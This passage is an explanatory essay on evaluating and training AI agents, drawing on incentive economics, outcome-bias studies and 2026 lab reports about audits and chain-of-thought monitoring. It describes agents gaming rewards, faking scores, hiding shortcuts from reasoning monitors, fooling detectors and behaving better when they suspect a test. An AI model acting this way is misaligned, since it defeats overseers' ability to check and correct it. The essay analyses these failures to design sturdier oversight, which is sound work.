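In one of the paper's examples, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine can fail because of the parts he maintains or a part he can't control. If the employer can tell which part failed, the contract can pay him more for the same running time when the failure wasn't his responsibility. Similarly, an evaluator who knows that a hotel's website was down can avoid blaming the assistant for a missing booking.

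The principle assumes that the signal costs nothing and that the employer fixes the payment rule in advance. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) addresses a more technical assumption and gives a new condition for cases where the worker might be tempted by a large change in effort as well as a small one. For AI agents, the most important assumption is that the worker chooses only how hard to work. He can't neglect the machine and spend the time impressing the supervisor, whereas an agent that can edit its own log can neglect its task and make the log look good instead.

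### Watching an expert's actions

Evidence can do harm even if nobody falsifies it. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) considers an expert who wants to seem able and whose pay doesn't depend on results. In his example, situations A and B are equally likely and call for different actions. Good experts always recognise A but can only guess in B, while bad experts guess in both. Half of all experts are good, and none of them knows which kind they are.

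If the evaluator sees only whether the action worked, experts do best by following their own judgement. They are then right 75% of the time in A and 50% in B, or 62.5% overall.

Now suppose the evaluator also sees which action the expert took, and expects experts to follow their own judgement. An expert who thinks the situation is B can still act as if it were A. If it turns out to be A, the evaluator will think there is a two-thirds chance that the expert is good, whereas acting for B would have shown that they are bad. If it turns out to be B, the evaluator learns nothing about the expert's ability from either action. Acting for A therefore never makes the expert look worse and sometimes makes them look better. The best outcome still possible is that all experts take the same action whatever they think. They are then right only half the time, and the evaluator can't tell the good ones from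 the bad.

In this model, only the fear of a visible failure discourages experts from conforming, so it is safer to show their actions if the consequences are shown too. Prat infers that an action shouldn't be disclosed before its consequences are. This is awkward for MONA, where an evaluator judges each action by how promising it looks before its consequences are known. An agent that suspects an unusual bug might learn to investigate the usual one, because that is what evaluators expect a good programmer to do. The drawback is similar to the one in the AlphaGo example, but here the evaluator also learns less about which agents are capable.

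Once the expert has acted, the evaluator always gains by looking at the actions, so a person will find it hard to keep a promise not to look. A developer can keep that promise more easily by leaving the actions out of a judge's input, although this also hides any misconduct that doesn't affect the result.

Fox and Van Weelden, in *Costly transparency*, show that letting an evaluator see consequences can make an expert's decisions worse when one kind of mistake does more harm than another. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that a file is a duplicate. Deleting a file that somebody needs does 10 units of harm, and keeping a duplicate does 1. On average, deleting the file does 2 units of harm and keeping it does 0.8, so the agent should keep it. But if the evaluator will find out whether the file was a duplicate, an agent that wants to be proved right will delete it.

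### How much weight to give a score

An evaluator who has to use evidence that agents can manipulate can still choose how much weight to give it. Frankel and Kartik (2022) show in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that the best weight is lower than the one that best fits the data. A small version of their model, with random noise added, shows why.

Let $q$ be the true quality of an agent's work, with mean 0 and variance 1. The evaluator sees a score

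$$x = q + m + \text{noise},$$

where $m$ is manipulation and the noise has variance 0.25. The evaluator subtracts the average amount of manipulation and multiplies the rest by a weight $b$ to get the rating. Manipulation pays more when the rating depends more on the score, so $m = kb$, where $k$ is the agent's skill at manipulating and has nothing to do with $q$. The average squared difference between the rating and the true quality is then

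$$(1-b)^2 + 0.25\,b^2 + b^4\,\mathrm{Var}(k).$$

The first term is the error from responding too little to real quality, the second comes from the noise, and the third comes from differences in skill between agents. The third term grows with the fourth power of $b$ because a higher weight makes agents manipulate the score more and also passes more of that manipulation into the rating.

If every agent is equally skilled, $\mathrm{Var}(k) = 0$, and subtracting the average removes the manipulation completely. The best weight is 0.8 and the error is 0.20. Manipulation harms accuracy only when the evaluator can't tell how much of a particular score is due to it. With $\mathrm{Var}(k) = 4$, the results are very different:

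| How the evaluator chooses the weight | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Keeps the old weight | 0.80 | 1.84 |
| Refits the weight until it stops changing | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Allows for how agents will respond | 0.40 | 0.50 |

An evaluator who keeps the old weight does worse than one who never looks at the score. Refitting the weight helps, but not immediately. When agents respond to a weight of 0.8, their scores contain so much manipulation that the weight that best fits the new data is only 0.26. Agents then manipulate less, the scores become more trustworthy, and the next fit gives 0.66. The weight keeps swinging until it settles at 0.47.

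A weight of 0.47 best fits the data it produces, so lowering it slightly hardly reduces how well the evaluator uses those data. But even a slight reduction makes agents manipulate less. The best weight is therefore lower, at about 0.40. The evaluator has to commit to it, because the weight that best fits the data agents produce in response is 0.53. Frankel and Kartik prove more generally that when ratings are a straight-line function of the score, the best weight is always above zero and below the one that refitting settles on.

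In this example, removing all the noise would lower the error only from 0.50 to 0.46, while halving every agent's skill at manipulation would lower it to 0.37. This suggests that a developer with these numbers should make the score harder to tamper with before making it more precise.

RLHF can already do something similar by raising the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which has the same effect on the objective as multiplying the reward by a smaller weight. But the example treats each agent's skill at manipulation as fixed, and training can increase it. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the best weight falls towards zero as the data become easier to manipulate, so a weight that suits an agent early in training may be too high later. Their argument for a smaller weight also reverses if the evaluator wants to measure skill at manipulation, as a safety tester might.

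### Tests that allow for cheating

An evaluator who only has to approve or reject the work can also change the pass mark. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) work out the best test when someone can secretly falsify its inputs. Their main example is a car maker whose software lowers a vehicle's emissions only during testing.

Suppose a developer wants to accept programs whose true score is at least 50 out of 100, and faking each point uses up 5% of what an agent gains from acceptance. Faking up to 20 points is then worthwhile, so a pass mark of 50 lets through programs with true scores as low as 30. Raising the pass mark to 70 makes the developer accept exactly the right programs, because agents whose programs score between 50 and 70 will fake the missing points, while those below 50 would have to fake more than 20.

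If faking is easier, even a pass mark of 100 may not be enough to deter it. Suppose agents find it worthwhile to fake up to 60 points. An agent whose program has a true score of 46 must fake 54 points to pass, which uses up 90% of the benefit of acceptance. The best test then accepts such a program 10% of the time if the agent reports its score honestly, which is just enough to remove the incentive to fake. The developer knowingly accepts a few bad programs to avoid accepting nearly all of them.

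This solution suits a regulator better than a developer who is training an agent, because it relies on acceptable programs faking their scores. Training on the results would reinforce the faking, and the agent might then fake scores where doing so causes more damage. Faking may also be too easy for the method to work, since an agent with access to a score file can change it with one command. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that if falsification takes no effort or expense, the test can be informative only if falsification can be detected.

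### Qualities that nobody measures

Agents can also respond to a rating without falsifying anything, by neglecting what the rating doesn't cover. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt an older economic model of workers with several tasks. In their version, an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort between several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A share $\lambda$ of the agent's motivation comes from the evaluation, and the rest comes from the developer's real aims, which the agent has partly absorbed in training.

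Suppose a developer cares equally about a program's speed and security but measures only speed, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. An agent with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives speed twice the weight of security and spends 80% of its effort on speed. With $\lambda = 0.9$, that share rises to 99%. Wang and Huang prove that such an agent always does worse by the developer's standards than one that fully shares the developer's aims.

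They recommend measuring more qualities, but in their model this can make the work worse. With ten equally important qualities and $\lambda = 0.5$, the developer gets worse work by measuring three than by measuring one, and has to measure seven before the work is better again. Each newly measured quality draws effort away from all the unmeasured ones. The model exaggerates this danger because it fixes the total effort and assumes the agent already knows how to do the work. In real evaluations, agents also learn to do things they couldn't do before.

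Full coverage gets harder as an agent gets more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and forty form 780, and an agent might use any pair badly. An evaluator who can check five things per tool can cover 50 of the 55 tools and pairs when there are ten tools, but only 200 of 820 when there are forty. Wang and Huang conclude that coverage falls towards zero as tools are added unless evaluation effort grows with the square of their number.

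The paper argues against relying on a single check of the final result, which would cover every pair that affected it, because a single score can control only one direction in a space of many qualities. This isn't convincing, because the developer's aim in the paper's model is also a single number, so one accurate score would be enough, though it would be hard to get. The paper also conjectures, without proving it, that sufficiently capable agents will put effort into making their work harder to evaluate, in which case measuring more might no longer help.

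### Judging a decision by its luck

The discussion so far assumes that the evaluator uses the evidence rationally. Real evaluators tend to give outcomes some weight even when the outcomes add no new information.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers began asking students whether outcomes should count. Seven of the eight said no, but those seven still rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

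Medical cases leave room for doubt about what the doctor knew, so another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take \$200 or an 80% chance of \$300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The wheel's result also affected their rating of the decision to take the \$200, which was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

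The last result complicates the case for full hindsight in the simulated shop. Telling a customer about the cheaper dishwasher gives them information the chatbot could have provided. But if the result of the rejected option depended on luck, showing it to the evaluator gives them a second irrelevant fact to react to.

Outcome bias is different from hindsight bias, which makes a known outcome seem obvious. Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities to separate the two, but outside a laboratory both biases can combine. An evaluator who learns that a hotel was overbooked may think the assistant should have predicted it, and may also mark the assistant down for the bad result.

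Outcomes can still be legitimate evidence if the evaluator doesn't know what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker might be trying to deceive the evaluator. Suppose half of all agents ignore warnings and fail 40% of the time, while the other half fail 10% of the time. A failure then raises the probability that the agent ignored a warning from 50% to 80%. But if a reliable record already shows whether the agent ignored a warning, the failure adds no information about what the agent did. It then meets Holmstrom's condition for a worthless signal, and outcome bias is the tendency to use such signals in judging the agent.

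### Replications and corrections

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Each person saw only one outcome, so nobody could copy a rating they had given the other version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought outcomes should count, but the 44 who didn't also gave higher ratings after a success, averaging 1.71 compared with 0.96 after a failure.

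The evidence is weaker for moral judgements. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* reports that its main test did not confirm an earlier finding that chance outcomes affect how ethical a decision seems. The heart operation study used a single scenario, so the effect may differ in size for ratings of software or travel bookings.

Since people who reject outcome bias still show it, telling raters to ignore the result is unlikely to be enough. Aiyer and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Sezer and colleagues reduced the bias by drawing people's attention to the decision maker's intentions before they gave a rating. For an AI agent, this could mean asking raters to write down what the agent knew and what risks it took before they learn what happened. But if the agent writes the account of its intentions, it gains another way to influence the rating.

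A developer can also measure the bias. In *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, Damnjanović and colleagues add a version of each decision with no outcome to see how far good and bad outcomes each move the rating. The same design would work with model judges, using one trajectory with a good ending, a bad ending or no ending. The cases would have to be ones where the outcome was a matter of luck, because otherwise a change in the rating might be a reasonable response to new evidence.

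### When averaging over many cases helps

Bad luck in one case may not matter much to a learning algorithm that sees thousands. Suppose an agent has to move a customer database to a new server. The careful strategy makes a backup first and finishes on time 90% of the time. The reckless strategy skips the backup and finishes on time 98% of the time, but otherwise destroys the data. Finishing on time is worth 1, finishing late is worth 0, and losing the data costs 100. The careful strategy is worth 0.9 on average, and the reckless one is worth

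$$0.98 \times 1 - 0.02 \times 100 = -1.02.$$

A rater who gives 1 for every success and 0 for every failure will give the reckless strategy an average of 0.98 and the careful one 0.90. Training on these ratings teaches the agent to skip the backup. Rating more cases makes this result more certain, because a late database and a lost one both score 0.

If the rater instead scores each outcome at its full value, averaging does help, but it can take many cases. Twenty reckless runs have a 67% chance of including no disaster, which would make the strategy look perfect. Over 100 runs the chance is 13%, and over 300 it is 0.2%. These figures assume that the runs fail independently. If all 300 depend on the same server and a fault there would destroy everything at once, they may provide little more evidence about that risk than a single run.

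Most human raters consider more than whether a decision succeeded. In the replication, a good outcome added 1.1 points to the rating of a decision. If outcomes had the same effect on ratings in the database case, the reckless strategy's higher success rate would raise its average rating by only $0.08 \times 1.1 \approx 0.09$ points. A rater who noticed the missing backup and took off a tenth of a point would cancel that advantage. Over many cases, outcome bias of this size does little damage if the rater can see how the agent made its decision. It is more dangerous when the rater sees only the result, or when the developer judges an agent on a handful of runs.

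Luck also matters more if the developer trains only on the best attempts. Say one strategy always scores 6, while another scores 10 with 30% probability and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3. If the agent tries each strategy four times and the developer keeps only the highest-scoring attempt, there is a 76% chance that it will come from the second strategy. With eight tries each, the chance is 94%. Collecting more attempts therefore makes the training worse, unless the developer averages the scores for each strategy before choosing which to reinforce.

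## Using what evaluators see for checking instead of training

Besides averaging outcomes, a developer can keep some of them out of training altogether. Suppose someone phones hotels to ask whether the assistant's bookings exist. If a missing booking lowers the assistant's reward, training reinforces whatever gets the hotel to confirm the booking. That is usually a real booking, but it could be a provisional one that lapses after the call. Training doesn't reinforce that trick if only the developer hears the answers and uses the calls as an audit, a check whose results never affect the reward. The unseen tests in MONA's programming experiment were an audit of this kind.

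### Training on a test or saving it for the end

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) illustrates the difference between checking and training with a developer who has many ideas for training an AI. Only 10% of these ideas produce an aligned AI, meaning one with the goals its developer intended. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail, but a misaligned model that fails would need only a small change to pass.

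If the developer runs the test only after training and discards every model that fails, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of 100 pass, so a passing model is 50% likely to be aligned. If the developer instead penalises failure during training, MacDermott expects misaligned models to learn to pass, which would bring that probability back to about 10%. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is a judgement about how training would go.

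Saving the test is expensive, since only 18 models in 100 pass and the developer has to train five or six for each one they keep. It can also be the wrong choice. A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, starts from Bayes' rule:

$$\text{odds(aligned, given a pass)} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \text{odds(aligned)}.$$

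With the test held back, this is $9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 1$, or 50%. Suppose training on the test makes every model pass, so that the fraction drops from 9 to 1, but also raises the share of aligned models to 60%. The test no longer helps distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones, but the developer is better off because a model that passes now has a 60% chance of being aligned instead of 50%.

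Suppose Liang and colleagues had kept the outcomes of purchases in the simulated shop out of training and used them only for checking. They would have discovered that the chatbot was lying about televisions, but it would have kept lying, because an agent can't learn directly from information kept out of its training.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

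If the signs of hacking track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a 10% drop while the total rose by 26%.

This was a small run that produced no released model. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning it. The size of the effect may not carry over to other companies' models. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

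OpenAI had also found in 2025 that a model penalized for writing about its intention to cheat can learn to hide the intention and keep cheating. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call the chance to read models' reasoning "fragile", partly because of this kind of training pressure. But reasoning stayed legible in some earlier experiments despite similar pressure, according to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*.

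Reasoning is especially bad to penalise because the agent can change it without changing anything else. Outcomes don't have this weakness if they are in a record the agent can't alter.

### Auditing the hotel assistant

Suppose a developer rewards the hotel assistant whenever the booking site shows a confirmed room. This check is quick and inexpensive, and the developer can run it on every booking. The developer also has a separate team pick 200 bookings at random each month and phone the hotels the day before the guests arrive. The results go to the developer, not to the learning algorithm.

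| | First month | Third month |
|---|---|---|
| Rated success, all bookings | 90% | 98% |
| Audited success, 200 random bookings | 84% | 78% |
| Gap (points) | 6 | 20 |

With 200 calls, each audited figure has a margin of error of five or six points, so the fall from 84% to 78% could easily be chance. The developer would need to audit about 800 calls a month to be confident that a fall of that size was real. But the gap between rated and audited success has grown by 14 points, which is very unlikely to be chance. What the assistant learned in between mostly raised its ratings without getting more guests a room.

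This comparison works only if the sample is random. If the team phoned only after complaints, it would find many missing bookings but couldn't tell how common they were. It would also miss guests who hadn't yet discovered the problem.

The team should phone the hotels itself, because an assistant that made the calls and reported the answers would be auditing its own work. The assistant also shouldn't be able to tell which bookings the team will check, or it might behave well only on those. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test in a single environment, but other evidence suggests that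 models notice tests without being told. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures, in which a judge found that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. Phoning about ordinary bookings after the assistant has finished avoids the problem, because nothing in the task marks it as a test.

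The developer should also keep a second check out of training, one that can fail for different reasons than the check used in the reward. The Bellevue's faulty system confirms rooms that don't exist, and it would send a confirmation email for such a room as well as updating the booking site. Auditing the emails would find nothing wrong, but a receptionist who could see that the hotel was full would probably notice the error.

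Reading the assistant's reasoning might not reveal the fault either, because the assistant can learn to favour the Bellevue without reasoning about why. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that reading a model's reasoning misses harms that don't require complex reasoning, and recommends the method as one layer of protection among several.

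### Acting on an audit without using it up

Once the calls show that most of the missing rooms are at the Bellevue, the developer could add the calls to the reward. That would teach the assistant to avoid the hotel, but it would require far more calls, and the calls would no longer be an independent check. A narrower remedy is to stop rewarding confirmations from the Bellevue until it repairs its system. Training can then continue on the booking site's records, and next month's calls will show whether the gap has closed.

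*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that developers should be more open to training on some measures of good behaviour while keeping others for evaluation. A few results suggest that training may be safe when the measures are strong and diverse enough. In the hotel case, a developer with three independent checks could use one in the reward and still have two for auditing, but a developer with only one check would have none left.

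Held-back results still influence training if the developer uses them to choose between versions of the assistant. Suppose 20 versions all have a true success rate of 80%, and the developer makes 100 calls for each. By luck alone, the top-scoring version will typically score about 87%. Another 100 calls for that version would correct the overestimate.

New calls won't help if one version's lead comes from something the calls can't detect. For example, it might make provisional bookings that lapse the evening before arrival, a few hours after the team phones. That version will stay ahead in every new sample. The developer would need a different check, such as asking guests whether they got their rooms.

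Selection is still a much weaker pressure than training. Choosing one of 20 versions conveys at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits from the audit, while a pass or fail on each of a million bookings can convey up to a million bits. Training can also build up a trick gradually through small improvements in reward, whereas selection can only favour a trick that one of the 20 versions already has. MacDermott acknowledges that developers usually also use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Doing so makes the check more like a training target, though in ordinary machine learning the practice causes much less overfitting than training does.

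How many times a developer can safely consult an audit depends on how they use the results. Deciding whether to stop a run or release a model lets much less information from the audit shape the model than adjusting the reward every week until the audited figure improves. After enough weeks of such adjustments, the developer is in effect training on the phone calls by hand.

A held-back measure can also get worse even when nobody uses it to choose anything. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (Aether Research, 2026) reports experiments with Qwen3-8B, a small model that could pass programming tasks by hard-coding the answer to a public test. The model earned a point for passing and lost up to a point if one detector rated its work suspicious. Other detectors rated the same work without affecting the reward. Some were language models, and others were probes, which are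 simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity.

In one run, a model trained against a weak judge learned to fool it by declaring hundreds of times that its code was perfect. A stronger judge, held back from training, wasn't fooled, but it began to rate honest solutions as suspicious too, because the model also praised those. The chance that the stronger judge would rate a random hack as more suspicious than a random honest solution fell from 99.6% to 81.0%. Training against a probe also made the language-model judges worse on average, whereas training against a strong judge improved most of the other detectors.

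These results come from one small model in one environment, and many of the effects are uncertain. But every detector read what the agent wrote, so a change in the agent's writing could affect all of them at once. A phone call to a hotel doesn't depend on the assistant's prose, so it should be less vulnerable. The Aether researchers found that detectors usually got worse gradually, so consulting them a few times during training would give earlier warning than waiting until the end. They also warn that frequent checks can turn into optimising for the held-back measure.

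### What laboratories reported in 2026

Keeping information out of the reward is harder than it sounds. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) examines Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected two earlier models, and a separate error had exposed the reasoning of one of them in under 0.01% of episodes.

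Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks someone who inspected 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of inputs are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none is about 0.02%. For the smaller error, the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding anything. Redwood also suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a recorded run and checks whether the reward changes. A hotel developer could do the same with the phone results.

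OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of exposure and found that graders had seen the reasoning in some of its training runs. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026), Redwood Research largely accepts OpenAI's conclusion that this did little damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a standard measure of how informative the reasoning was stayed fairly constant. But Redwood points out that this evidence couldn't rule out a small, specific change, such as a model learning not to mention a bad goal it had previously mentioned in one run in a thousand.

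All three companies now treat exposing a model's reasoning to the reward as a mistake, though Anthropic relied little on reading the model's reasoning in its safety case for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that a model that never loses reward for its reasoning has no incentive to disguise it, and that training favours reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer.

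Avoiding direct pressure on a model's reasoning may not be enough to keep it easy to monitor. TNW (2026), a technology news site, reported that the reasoning of OpenAI's model Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that the company's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI attributes this to growing capability rather than direct pressure on the reasoning, since Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning and has more control over what it writes.

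Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes an added training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. In three models whose reasoning had become less informative, this restored most or all of the lost monitorability. The method doesn't penalise the model for revealing a shortcut, so it avoids the incentive that backfired in the Argon run. But it does make informative reasoning a training target, so a developer who used it would still want an outcome check that was not used in training.
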